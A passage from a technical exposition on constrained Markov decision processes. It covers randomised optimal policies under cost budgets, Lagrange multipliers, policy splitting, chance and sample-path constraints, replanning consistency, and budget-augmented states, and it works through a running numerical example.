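A designer who wants to rule out the harm entirely can use backward elimination before computing any averages, because the elimination depends on whether a transition is possible, not on how often it occurs. The designer can also count total visits without discounting or averaging, so that even one visit to F gives a cost of 1. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) studies this criterion for processes with a cost-free final state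 and shows that every corner with finite counts still comes from a deterministic stationary policy. The restriction to finite counts matters because a policy that never reaches the final state, such as "always safe" when Z is the final state, makes infinitely many visits elsewhere.

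## What changes when the constraint permits a small amount of the costly action?

Suppose the designer of the running example raises the budget on the cost at (F,stop) from 0 to 0.081. Every policy satisfies x(F,stop) = 0.81 x(A,risky), so the new limit is equivalent to

x(A,risky) ≤ 0.1

Each unit of x(A,risky) earns 15 but takes away ten safe visits to A that would have earned 1 each, for a net gain of 5. The optimal policy therefore uses the whole allowance. The flow equation for A leaves 9 visits for the safe action, so the return is 9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 10.5. Of the 9.1 total visits to A, 0.1 use the risky action, so the policy plays risky with probability 0.1/9.1 = 1/91 at each step in A, and safe otherwise.

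No deterministic stationary policy within the budget does as well. The "always safe" policy earns 10, and the "risky at once" policy has an expected cost of 0.81, ten times the limit.

### Why the best policy may randomise

The line x(A,risky) = 0.1 runs across the triangle of occupancy measures and cuts off the "risky at once" corner. What remains has four corners:

| Corner | x(A,safe) | x(A,dull) | x(A,risky) | Return |
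|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Always dull | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Safe, sometimes risky | 9 | 0 | 0.1 | 10.5 |
| Dull, sometimes risky | 0 | 9 | 0.1 | 6 |

The last two corners are new. They lie partway along edges of the old triangle, so they correspond to policies that randomise, and one of these corners has the highest return in this example. Prohibiting the action entirely cannot create new corners, because it leaves only a face of the polytope, and every corner of a face is already a corner of the polytope.

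The optimal policy can still be deterministic when the budget is positive. If the safe action earned 2 per step, "always safe" would be optimal with or without the budget. The optimum is also deterministic when the budget is exactly 0.81, because the line touches the triangle only at the "risky at once" corner.

### Counting the extra actions

To see how much randomisation several budgets can require, turn each one into an equation by adding an unknown w_i ≥ 0 for the unused part of the allowance:

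Σ x(s,a) c_i(s,a) + w_i = d_i

With k states and K budgets there are now k + K equations, so at most k + K unknowns can be positive at a corner. If more were positive, they could change in some direction without breaking any equation. A small step either way would keep them positive. The point would then lie midway between two feasible points, so it could not be a corner.

If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one positive entry, so at most K entries are left over. An optimal stationary policy therefore needs at most K more actions than a deterministic one. These extra actions may lie in K different states, or they may all lie in a single state, where the policy randomises among K + 1 actions. States that the policy never visits do not change the count, because their flow equations contain none of the positive entries and we can drop each such state together with its equation.

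In the running example, the budget of 0.081 gives five equations, and the optimal policy has five positive entries, one each for T, F and Z and two for A. With a budget of 1, "risky at once" would be optimal and would leave 0.19 of the budget unused. The unused part would be the fifth positive unknown, so the policy could not include an extra action. A budget can therefore add an action only if the policy uses all of it.

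Prohibitions also don't increase the number of extra actions an optimal policy needs. The equation for a prohibition contains only entries that equal zero, so it doesn't restrict the positive ones. With a thousand prohibitions and one positive budget, an optimal policy needs at most one extra action.

Ross proved this limit in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) for long-run average reward with K constraints on average cost. He assumed finitely many states and actions and a *unichain* process, meaning that every deterministic stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class, a group of states that the process keeps returning to once it has entered. The running example is not unichain, because both A and Z are recurrent classes under "always safe". *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extends the result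 to countably many states under much weaker conditions.

In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved the same limit for discounted problems with countably many states, assuming that some policy is feasible. They also assumed that the action sets are compact, that transition probabilities vary continuously with the action, and that the rewards are upper semicontinuous, meaning they can jump up but not down at a limit. With finitely many states and actions, only the feasibility assumption matters.

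*Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies a version of this limit from Altman's book to trials in which earlier patients' outcomes influence how later patients are treated. An optimal design needs no more randomised decisions than it has constraints. The counting argument also works for some other objectives. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies conditional value at risk, an average over one tail of the reward distribution. Its linear program has at most two more constraints than there are states, and one variable outside the occupancy measure must be positive. The paper also assumes that every policy visits every state in the long run, so at most one state needs randomisation.

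### What an extra unit of budget is worth

To measure how much return a budget gives up, put a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost and credit the policy with the value of its allowance:

L(x,λ) = Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) + λ (d − Σ x(s,a) c(s,a))

The bracket is the unused part of the budget. It is never negative for a feasible policy, so L is at least that policy's return. The maximum of L over all occupancy measures is therefore at least the best return within the budget, for any multiplier λ ≥ 0. If a feasible policy exists, the two are equal for some λ, by linear programming duality. This value is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the budget, written λ*.

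In the running example, "always safe" gives L = 10 + 0.081λ, and "risky at once" gives L = 15 − 0.81λ + 0.081λ. The larger of these is smallest where they meet, at

λ* = 5/0.81 ≈ 6.17

Both then equal 10.5, the best return within the budget.

The multiplier also tells us whether the policy uses the budget up. Let x* be an optimal occupancy measure and C(x*) its expected cost. At the price λ*, L(x*,λ*) cannot exceed the largest value of L, which equals the return of x*. So λ*(d − C(x*)) cannot be positive. Neither factor is negative, hence

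λ* (d − C(x*)) = 0

Complementary slackness applies to budgets as well as to state-action pairs. If the optimal policy leaves part of a budget unused, that budget's Lagrange multiplier is zero, so a positive multiplier means that the policy uses the whole budget.

When the budget is binding, the multiplier is the return gained per extra unit of budget. For a budget d between 0 and 0.81, the best return in the example is 10 + 5d/0.81, so increasing the budget from 0.081 to 0.091 adds about 0.062. Above 0.81, the best return stays at 15 and the multiplier is zero. At exactly 0.81, any multiplier between 0 and 6.17 satisfies the conditions. The optimal policy then uses the whole budget, but the budget is not binding because removing it would not increase the return.

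The action probabilities change less evenly than the return. If u = d/0.81 is the permitted number of risky choices, the policy chooses risky with probability u/(10 − 9u) at each step in A. This probability is 1/11 at half of the full budget and 1 at the full budget. *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) studies how optimal randomised policies depend on the budgets, and uses the analysis to improve an algorithm by Feinberg and Shwartz.

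Knowing the multiplier is not enough to find the policy. If we subtract λ* from the reward at (F,stop), "always safe" and "risky at once" tie at 10, and so does every mixture of them. Dull is still worse, with a gap of 0.5. The multiplier therefore determines which actions are worth using, but not how often to use them. "Always safe" and "risky at once" are both optimal for the adjusted reward, but the first uses none of the budget and the second exceeds it. Szepesvári warns that this happens whenever the constrained problem has no deterministic solution.

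### Caps on individual pairs

A designer can also limit each state-action pair separately, by requiring x(s,a) ≤ u(s,a). Each cap is a budget whose cost is 1 at one pair and 0 everywhere else. Every cap has its own multiplier, and complementary slackness becomes

λ(s,a) (u(s,a) − x(s,a)) = 0

A state-action pair can have a positive Lagrange multiplier only if it is *saturated*, meaning that its visits have reached the cap. If many pairs share a single budget, the policy can divide the allowed visits among them, but under separate caps it cannot transfer unused visits from one pair to another.

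Suppose the designer caps (A,risky) at 0.1 and, to limit wear on a machine, caps (A,safe) at 5. The flow equation for A then requires 4 visits to (A,dull). The optimal policy plays safe, dull and risky with probabilities 50/91, 40/91 and 1/91, and its return is 5 + 2 + 1.5 = 8.5. With two caps, the policy uses two additional actions, both in A. It now uses dull, although nothing about dull has changed, because the visits removed from safe have to go elsewhere.

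Raising the cap on safe by one visit would replace a visit to dull, increasing the return by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Allowing one more visit to risky would replace ten visits to dull, increasing the return by 15 − 5 = 10. If safe had no cap, the extra visit to risky would replace ten visits to safe instead, and the increase would be only 5. The gain from raising one cap therefore depends on which other caps are saturated. Raising a cap of 20 on dull would gain nothing, since no policy can visit a pair more than ten times.

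Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total discounted visits to a state, which they call its density. One of their examples is a fleet of electric vehicles in Manhattan, where each charging station can serve only so many vehicles. Every state has one multiplier for its upper limit and another for its lower limit. The method subtracts the upper multiplier from the reward in that state, adds the lower one, and solves the adjusted problem with an ordinary learning algorithm. It then estimates the densities. If a state's density is above its upper limit, the method raises the upper multiplier, and if the density is below that limit, it lowers the multiplier, but never below zero. The cycle repeats until every limit holds and only the limits that have been reached have positive multipliers.

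Qin and colleagues argue that density is easier to interpret than a hand-tuned cost function. They also describe a budget on expected cost as a special case of a density constraint, since expected cost is a weighted sum of densities. This holds only if the constraint limits the sum itself. Separate caps on each state cannot in general express the same restriction, because they don't let fewer visits to one state offset extra visits to another.

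A cap can also apply at each time step instead of to a discounted total. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) limits the probability of being in each state at every step. The usual backward calculation fails under these limits because it chooses the best action in each state separately. Whether one state exceeds its limit depends on how many other states send the process there, so the choices have to be coordinated.

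El Chamie and Açıkmeşe simulate a swarm of vehicles on a 3 × 3 grid. One cell earns 10 per step and may hold at most half of the swarm. The middle cell earns 5 and may hold at most 5 percent. All the vehicles start on the far side of the middle cell. The best unconstrained policy sends them through it, with 80 percent of the swarm there at once, and then gathers them all in the cell worth 10. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe compute a randomised policy that respects every limit from any permitted starting distribution. They guarantee a minimum return but do not claim that the policy is optimal.

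### Splitting a policy into deterministic ones

The optimal occupancy measure for the budget of 0.081 lies one tenth of the way from "always safe" to "risky at once". The agent can therefore obtain it by choosing at random, once at the start, to follow "risky at once" with probability 0.1 and "always safe" otherwise. This gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 visits to safe and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to risky, the same as the policy that chooses risky with probability 1/91 at each step.

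Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, give a formula for the weights in such a mixture. To *split* a policy at a state y, consider each action a that it uses there and the policy that always takes a in y but otherwise acts as before. The weight of that policy is

x(y,a) / (visits to y when the policy always takes a there)

The weight is 9/10 for safe and 0.1/1 for risky. These weights differ from the probabilities of choosing each action at each step, which are 90/91 and 1/91, because safe leads back to A and risky does not.

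Splitting a policy at every state where it randomises eventually leaves only deterministic policies. With K budgets, an optimal mixture needs at most K + 1 of them, because K cuts can create a corner only inside a face of the original polytope with at most K dimensions. Any point in such a face is a weighted average of at most K + 1 of the face's corners. The example with caps on safe and risky needs three policies, "always safe", "always dull" and "risky at once", with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove the same limit for undiscounted total costs, under conditions that ensure no policy with infinitely many visits is optimal.

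Denardo and colleagues also show how to order the deterministic policies so that each differs from the next in only one state, though some may then need a weight of zero. In their example, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability and stays there, and the original policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in each state. The mixture gives weight 1/2 to each of two policies that choose different actions in both states, so the policy between them in the sequence has zero weight. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012) gives an efficient algorithm that finds such a sequence for any stationary policy.

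The agent can also play risky with probability 0.1 at time 0 and safe at every later step in A, which requires it to track the time but not to remember the initial draw. Feinberg and Shwartz prove that, under their assumptions, there is always an optimal policy of this kind, which randomises only before some fixed step and is stationary and deterministic from then on. By contrast, a stationary policy that randomises may have to do so infinitely often. For average reward with one constraint, Ross shows that a policy that can depend on the past does not need to randomise, because a round-robin policy, which takes turns instead of drawing at random, is also optimal.

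### The same budget with different chances of failure

Two policies with the same occupancy measure can have different chances of ever causing the harm, as the earlier coin-tossing example showed. With a budget of 0.081, the difference is larger. The policy that draws at every step still reaches F with probability one, but the policy that draws once at the start reaches it with probability only 0.1. A third policy, which takes the safe action for 22 steps and then the risky one, is deterministic and almost as good.

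| Policy | Expected discounted cost | Return | Probability of ever reaching F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky with probability 1/91 at each step in A | 0.081 | 10.5 | 1 |
| One draw at the start | 0.081 | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Safe for 22 steps, then risky | 0.080 | 10.49 | 1 |

The delayed policy is certain to cause the accident at time 24, but it stays within the budget because its discounted cost is 0.9²⁴, or about 0.080. A larger discount factor only delays the accident. With γ = 0.99, the same budget permits a policy that is certain to cause it at time 251.

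*EigenSafe* (2025), a paper on safety in robotics, measures safety by the probability that a system has not yet failed. It treats failure as permanent, so this probability never rises. Under the policy that draws once, at the start, the probability falls to 0.9 at time 2 and stays there. Under the policy that draws at every step, it falls below one half after 63 choices in A and below one tenth after 209, not counting the two-step delay before the harm occurs.

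A discounted budget does give some protection against early failure. If a policy reaches F by time t with probability p, its expected discounted cost is at least pγ^t, so a budget of d guarantees

p ≤ d/γ^t

In the running example, the chance of an accident by time 10 is therefore at most about 0.23 for any feasible policy. By time 24 the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the risk. The budget limits the lifetime risk only if the discount factor represents a real chance that the process ends at each step, in which case the limit is 0.081.

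Capping the probability of being in F at each time step does not solve the problem either. The policy that draws at every step is certain to fail over a long period, but its chance of being in F at any particular time is never more than 1/91, or about 0.011. A cap of 0.02 at every step would allow this policy. It would rule out the policy that draws once, at the start, which has a far smaller total risk but a 0.1 chance of being in F at time 2. To limit the total risk, the designer can cap the probability of being in either F or Z, because the process is always in one of these states after it first reaches F.

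Stationary policies no longer suffice when the constraint limits the probability of ever reaching F to 0.1. Any stationary policy that gives risky a positive probability eventually reaches F, so the best stationary policy is "always safe", with a return of 10. Choosing a policy at random once, at the start, satisfies the limit and earns 10.5. The theorem that stationary policies suffice for discounted constraints does not apply here, because the rewards are discounted but the new cost is not. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) uses mixtures of this kind for limits on the probability of failure during a run of fixed length. The controller draws a deterministic policy, which may depend on time, and follows it for the whole run.

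In the running example, the current state always shows whether the accident has happened. In general it may not, since a system can pass through an unsafe state and return to normal. The probability of a completely safe run then depends on the whole history. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) therefore extends the state with a nonnegative number, which turns the limit into an ordinary constraint on an expected total.

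Gan and Mandal (2026) propose a different remedy in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They point out that a budget measured only from the start lets low-cost histories make up for unacceptable ones, so they require the expected discounted future cost to stay within a state-dependent limit after every history the policy can produce. Limits of 0.081 in A, 0.9 in T and 1 in F rule out the delayed policy, whose expected future cost is 0.81 just before it takes the risk. These limits still permit the policy that draws at every step, whose expected future cost is 0.081 whenever the process is in A. A limit of 0.081 in every state would forbid risky altogether, because entering T makes a cost of 0.9 unavoidable.

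Under this stronger requirement, a policy that uses memory can achieve a higher return. In an example from Gan and Mandal, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third state where one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is zero in one starting state and 1 in the other two states. A stationary policy can never use the costly action, because its choice in the third state cannot depend on the starting state. A history-dependent policy can use the action when the process started in the state with a limit of 1, which gives a return of γ/2. Finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy under such limits is NP-hard, but Gan and Mandal give a polynomial-time method for finding history-dependent policies if small errors in return and cost are allowed.

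### Requiring a deterministic policy

A designer may want to avoid randomisation altogether. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees, which makes its decisions harder to explain and reproduce. But a deterministic policy can earn much less. With a budget of 0.80 in the running example, the best stationary policy earns about 14.94, while the best deterministic one still earns 10 because "risky at once" exceeds the budget by 0.01.

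Determinism also makes the computation harder. With randomisation, checking whether any policy satisfies the budgets is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. With one budget, determinism does not make this check harder, because some deterministic policy always attains the lowest expected cost. With two or more budgets, checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies them is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

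The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network has a closed route that visits every point exactly once. According to *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (2018), Filar and Krass first expressed this problem as a Markov decision process in 1994. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, showed that it is a special case of finding the best deterministic policy for a discounted problem with constraints. Szepesvári outlines a reduction for feasibility:

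1. Make each of the N points a state and each one-way link out of a point an action that follows it with certainty.
2. Choose a starting point and count the discounted visits to it.
3. Require this count to equal 1/(1 − γ^N), using one budget as an upper limit and another as a lower limit.

A deterministic stationary policy always takes the same link out of each point. If it first returns to the start after m steps, it repeats that loop for ever, and the discounted number of visits is

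1 + γ^m + γ^(2m) + … = 1/(1 − γ^m)

The policy cannot visit any other point twice before returning to the start, or it would repeat a smaller loop and never reach the start again. The number of steps it takes to return, m, is therefore at most N, and the discounted count of visits to the start equals 1/(1 − γ^N) only if the loop contains every point. If the policy never returns to the start, the count is 1, which is too low. A policy therefore satisfies both budgets if and only if it follows a Hamiltonian cycle, so a fast method for checking feasibility would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

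This correspondence fails for randomised policies. With N = 4 and γ = 1/2, the required count is 16/15. A two-step loop has a count of 4/3, and a route that never returns has a count of 1. Mixing them with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives exactly 16/15 without visiting all four points in one loop. The linear program allows such mixtures, so it can be easy to solve without showing whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists.

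*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that finding a feasible deterministic policy is also NP-hard when the process runs for a fixed number of steps. Checking every policy quickly becomes impractical. Mifrani and Noll's formula for the number of corners gives 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about 10¹⁵, for a process with ten states, two actions in each and five decisions.

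Near-optimal deterministic policies are easier to find than optimal ones. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds them in time polynomial in the problem size and the inverse of the permitted error. It handles limits on expected cost, limits that must hold with probability one, and limits that must hold at every moment of a run. This is compatible with the hardness results, which concern exact answers. In the Hamiltonian cycle reduction with γ = 1/2, the counts for loops of N and N − 1 steps differ by only about 2^(−N), so telling them apart would require an exponentially small error.

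## Does the policy stay optimal when the agent replans later?

A budget on expected cost limits expected harm as measured from the start of the process. Many agents, however, recompute their plan from time to time, treating the state they have reached as a new start. Replanning causes no problem when there are no constraints or only prohibitions, but with a positive budget, the new plan can contradict the old one.

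### One policy for every start

*Bellman's principle of optimality* is that a policy optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. It holds in an unconstrained process because V*(s) = max_a Q*(s,a) depends on the rewards in s and the values of the states that can follow, but not on where the process began. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state uses only state-action pairs with a gap of zero, so it loses nothing under any starting distribution. An agent that replans later can at most choose differently among equally good actions.

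An expected cost, by contrast, is an average over all starting states, so low cost from one start leaves room for high cost from another. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows the effect with two states, L and R. In L the agent can stay or move right, and in R it can only stay. In terms of costs, the values are:

| Pair | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in L | 0 | 0 |
| Move from L to R | 1 | 1 |
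| Stay in R | 1 | −1 |

The budget is zero, and γ = 0, so only the first step counts. Because one cost is negative, the zero budget is not a prohibition: starts in R can pay for moves out of L. Suppose the process starts in L with probability β, and the policy stays there with probability p. Then

return = β(1−p) + (1−β) = 1 − βp
cost = β(1−p) − (1−β)

The cost is at most zero when p ≥ (2β−1)/β. The return falls as p rises, so for β above one half the best choice is

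p* = (2β−1)/β

The optimal policy stays in L with probability 1/3 when β = 0.6, 2/3 when β = 0.75, and 1 when β = 1. No stationary policy is optimal for all three. If an agent plans for β = 0.6, then observes that it started in L and replans from there, it is now solving the problem with β = 1. Its plan therefore changes from moving right with probability 2/3 to always staying in L.

The negative cost is not essential. In the running example with a budget of 0.081, the optimal policy plays risky with probability 1/91 at each step in A. If half of all starts were in Z, where no harm can occur, the policy could play risky with probability 1/41 under the same budget.

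### Haviv's example

The conflict can also arise after the process has begun. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives an example that uses long-run averages and limits the expected fraction of time spent in a set of bad states. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) sets out the example's numbers, including the limit of 0.125. From the starting state x, the process goes with probability one half into chain 1, a group of states it never leaves, where it earns nothing and spends 0.2 of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches y, the only state with a choice. Action a leads to chain 2, which earns $10 per step, and action b leads to chain 3, which earns $20 per step and spends 0.1 of its time in bad states.

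Seen from x, action b gives an expected fraction of

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

Measured from x, choosing b in y exceeds the limit, so the only feasible policy chooses a. Measured from y, b gives 0.1, which is within the limit, and earns twice as much as a. An agent that replans in y with the original limit therefore switches to b, and if it always does this, it violates the limit measured from x.

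### Changing the limit along the way

Chong and colleagues reply that the principle never required the later problem to have the same constraint. Suppose the original policy is in y at time t with probability q, and the expected fraction of bad time from the other states it might be in is f. They show that the policy remains optimal from y if the limit d becomes

d_y = (d − (1−q) f) / q

In Haviv's example this is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05, and under that limit a is again the only feasible choice.

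The proof uses a Lagrange multiplier. If the multiplier times the cost is subtracted from the reward, the original policy satisfies a Bellman equation at every state it reaches, with the same multiplier throughout. The policy can become infeasible at y, but the new limit makes it feasible again. An agent would need to carry forward more than the multiplier, because the multiplier alone leaves safe and risky tied in the running example.

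The limit at y is tighter because of chain 1, which the process can no longer enter. Chong and colleagues describe the difference between 0.125 and 0.05 as constraint "spent" on the way from x to y, but the move uses up none of it, since no finite stretch of time affects a long-run average. As they acknowledge, Haviv's objection still applies after the repair, because the right decision in y still depends on something that did not happen.

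Their lottery example makes this harder to accept. A person wins a lottery with a small probability ε, and the expected fraction of time they spend broke should be at most 0.3. If they lose and behave prudently, they are broke only 0.2 of the time. The formula then sets the limit after a win at 0.2 + 0.1/ε, which is 10.2 if ε is one in a hundred. No fraction can exceed 1, so the winner may squander everything. The constraint allows this because winning is so rare that the winner's ruin barely changes the average.

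Whether this is a defect depends on what the budget is meant to limit. If an operator runs a thousand copies of Haviv's process and wants to limit the total harm, some copies will actually enter chain 1, and the copies in y should make up for the harm there. If the budget applies to each run separately, it makes little sense for an agent in y to give up reward because of a chain it has avoided.

### Replanning with a fresh budget

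In the running example, the agent could reset its budget to 0.081 at every step in A, solve the problem again and carry out only the first action of the new plan. The effect of this reset depends on which of several nearly equivalent plans the agent computes.

| Plan computed at each step | Resulting behaviour | Expected cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky with probability 1/91 at each step | As planned | 0.081 | 10.5 |
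| One draw now: risky with probability 0.1, otherwise always safe | A new draw at every step | 0.43 | 12.6 |
| Safe for 22 steps, then risky | Always safe | 0 | 10 |

The agent that draws once per plan exceeds its budget more than fivefold, although every plan it makes is feasible. The agent that plans to wait 22 steps postpones the risk forever. Only the stationary plan still works when the agent replans, because its expected future cost is 0.081 whenever the process is in A. But after a risky action, no plan satisfies a fresh budget of 0.081, since T already implies a cost of 0.9. If the planner only reports failure there, the agent has no policy to follow.

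Subtracting the cost incurred so far does not solve the problem for an agent that randomises. After a safe first step, the agent that drew once has incurred no cost, so it might conclude that it still has the whole budget, which is now 0.081/0.9 = 0.09 because discounting restarts from the present. If it keeps drawing with whatever probability this growing budget permits, its expected cost rises to about 0.50. This reasoning is wrong because the original plan had already assigned the entire budget to the case in which the draw came out risky.

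What the agent must carry forward is the share of the budget that its plan assigned to the situation it is now in. Let d be the current limit and d' the limit that applies after the next step. The shares are consistent if

expected current cost + γ × expected value of d' ≤ d

where both averages include the agent's own random choices. The plan with one draw assigns 0.9 to T after a risky draw and 0 to A after a safe one, and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. From then on, an agent in A faces a prohibition. The stationary plan assigns 0.9 to T and 0.081 to A, which also balances. An agent that remembers its share can replan as often as it likes without exceeding the original budget.

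### Limits that apply after every history

In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) treat the dependence on branches that did not occur as a fault in the problem, and they change the constraint. They study agents that cannot observe the state directly and instead act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In their main example, a rover must pass through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a one-half probability of being rocky, and rocks cause damage of 10. Tunnel B is known to be clear. The expected damage must not exceed 5.

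The rover's sensor is right 80 percent of the time. Expected damage in A rises to 8 if the sensor indicates rocks there and falls to 2 if it doesn't. The average is exactly 5, so entering A regardless of the reading is feasible, and it is also optimal. In half of all runs, the rover therefore enters a tunnel that is probably rocky, given the sensor reading, even though a clear tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

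Replanning avoids the rocks but reduces the rover's reward. In a simplified version, always choosing A earns 12 and choosing B at the outset earns 10. A rover that heads for A and replans after a bad reading switches to B late, so it earns less than if it had chosen B at the outset. Its first plan relied on staying with A even after a bad reading, which the rover does not do when it replans.

The remedy of Ho and colleagues is to require, after every history, that the cost so far plus the expected discounted future cost stay within the original limit. The allowance starts at the budget and changes by the rule

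d' = (d − c) / γ

where c is the expected cost of the latest step given the agent's belief. Subtraction works in this case because the requirement covers every history separately, including each outcome of the agent's own random draws. Ho and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is then optimal, provided any policy is feasible, and that Bellman's principle holds again.

In the running example, the allowance in A starts at 0.081 and grows by a factor of 1/0.9 with each safe step. The agent needs an allowance of at least 0.81 before entering T, which it first has after 22 safe steps. The optimal policy is therefore to take 22 safe steps and then take the risk. An agent that carries its allowance forward follows this policy instead of postponing the risk. The rule makes planning consistent but, unlike the fixed limits of Gan and Mandal, it permits this policy, which is certain to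 cause the accident.

### Limits on every run

Haviv proposes that the limit hold on every sample path, meaning every run apart from a set with probability zero, instead of only in expectation. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* shows that, for long-run average cost, this requirement is equivalent to the limit on expected average cost for some classes of process but leads to different optimal policies in many others. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* shows that if any policy meets such a limit, a stationary policy can meet it with a return as close to the optimum as desired.

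With long-run averages, a policy satisfies a sample-path limit from x exactly when it satisfies the same limit from every state it can reach. The lottery winner can no longer squander the money, because ruin after a win now counts in full. But Haviv's own example becomes infeasible, because half of all runs enter chain 1 and spend 0.2 of their time in bad states whatever the agent does.

Chong and colleagues suggest applying the limit only to chains 2 and 3, which depend on the agent's decision. Action b is then optimal from both x and y. The plan becomes consistent because the limit no longer covers the harm in chain 1, and the overall expected fraction is again 0.15. A designer who cares about total harm would not accept that, but one who wants to judge the agent only on what it controls might accept it.

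An optimal policy under prohibitions stays optimal when the agent replans. Prohibitions hold on every sample path, so no branch can use an allowance left unused on another. The agent reaches each later state having used none of its budget, and the limit there is still zero. Replanning with a new budget of zero is therefore the same as carrying the old one forward, and the agent faces the same reduced decision process throughout.

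### The remaining budget as part of the state

A positive budget that no run may exceed falls between these cases. For example, a vehicle whose tank holds three units of fuel makes two decisions. "Fast" earns 10 and uses one or two units with equal probability, while "wait" earns nothing and uses no fuel.

| Policy | Return | Expected fuel | Most fuel on any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast twice | 20 | 3 | 4 |
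| Fast once | 10 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Fast, then fast again if two units remain | 15 | 2.25 | 3 |

A budget of three on expected fuel lets the vehicle go fast twice, even though it then runs out of fuel one time in four. A hard limit rules this out. The best remaining policy requires tracking how much fuel is left, because the safe choice at the second step depends on how much the first step used. Without that information, the vehicle can go fast only once.

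Adding the remaining budget to the state supplies the missing information, as it did for the earlier limit on total damage. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do this for learning agents. They track a quantity z that starts at the budget and follows the same rule as before,

z' = (z − c) / γ

except that c is now the cost that actually occurred. Costs are nonnegative, so a run that has exceeded the limit can never return within it. Staying within the total budget therefore means keeping z at zero or above at every step. Sootla and colleagues attach an infinite loss to negative values of z, which turns the hard budget into a prohibition on a larger process. Bellman's equation holds there, and the best action depends on the current state and on z. The cost may have its own discount factor. If that factor is 1, as in their experiments, unspent allowance does not grow,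 and a hard limit of 0.081 in the running example would forbid the risky action for good.

To make the problem computable, Sootla and colleagues replace the infinite loss with a large finite number. Their method changes the simulated environment and leaves the learning algorithm almost unchanged, so they could combine it with several standard algorithms. In test runs on a pendulum swing-up task, the modified algorithms stayed within the budget, while some runs of methods that limit the average cost went over. In a harder navigation task, a few runs of the modified algorithm also exceeded the budget. The guarantee of probability one applies to the exact solution, which a trained policy only approximates.

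Sootla and colleagues also removed z from the state while keeping the loss for overspending. On a double pendulum, the agent became too cautious and left much of its budget unused. Removing z mattered little on the single pendulum, because all runs began in nearly the same position and had spent similar amounts by any given time. Including z also allowed an agent trained with randomly chosen budgets to follow a new budget without retraining. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies the general approach to problems with long-run average rewards.

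### How hard the larger problem is

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study policies whose accumulated cost must stay within a limit at every moment of every run. This is stricter than a limit on the final total when costs can be negative. For example, a car that runs out of fuel before it reaches a filling station cannot refuel there. They prove that a policy that can depend on the accumulated cost never needs to randomise. Every action it might randomly choose must be safe by itself, so it loses nothing by always taking the best one.

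This method can be slow because there may be many totals to track. McMahan and Zhu list the possible totals by working forwards from the start, adding each possible cost and discarding any action that could immediately push the total over the limit. Solving the enlarged process takes time proportional to the number of distinct totals, which can double with every step. If the costs are small whole numbers, few totals are possible and the method is fast. In general the problem is NP-hard, even with one state and two actions.

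The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. At step i, the agent either takes item i, with its value as reward and its weight as cost, or leaves it. Optimising under an expected budget would be easy in the same process, because the agent can take an item with some probability, which is equivalent to taking a fraction of it. With two or more hard budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard.

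Rounding the totals makes the problem manageable. If the agent rounds each cost down to a multiple of ℓ, its estimate after H steps is too low by at most Hℓ. The resulting policy earns at least the optimal return but may exceed the budget by up to Hℓ. In tests by McMahan and Zhu, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the rounded one took two seconds for 100 steps. Tightening the budget in advance restores strict safety, but even a slight cut to a hard budget can sharply lower the best return. With a tank of 2.9 units instead of 3, the vehicle can no longer risk a second fast step after using one unit, and its best return falls from 15 to 10. If the budget limited only the expected cost, the best return would change smoothly.

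McMahan later avoided this loss by tracking the return the agent still needs to earn, its demand, instead of its remaining budget. In each state, the agent chooses an action and assigns a demand to each possible next state, minimising cost while ensuring that the immediate reward plus the average next demand meets the current demand. Rounding the demands then makes the return slightly too low but does not break the budget. The method handles only one constraint, so the difficulty with several hard budgets remains.

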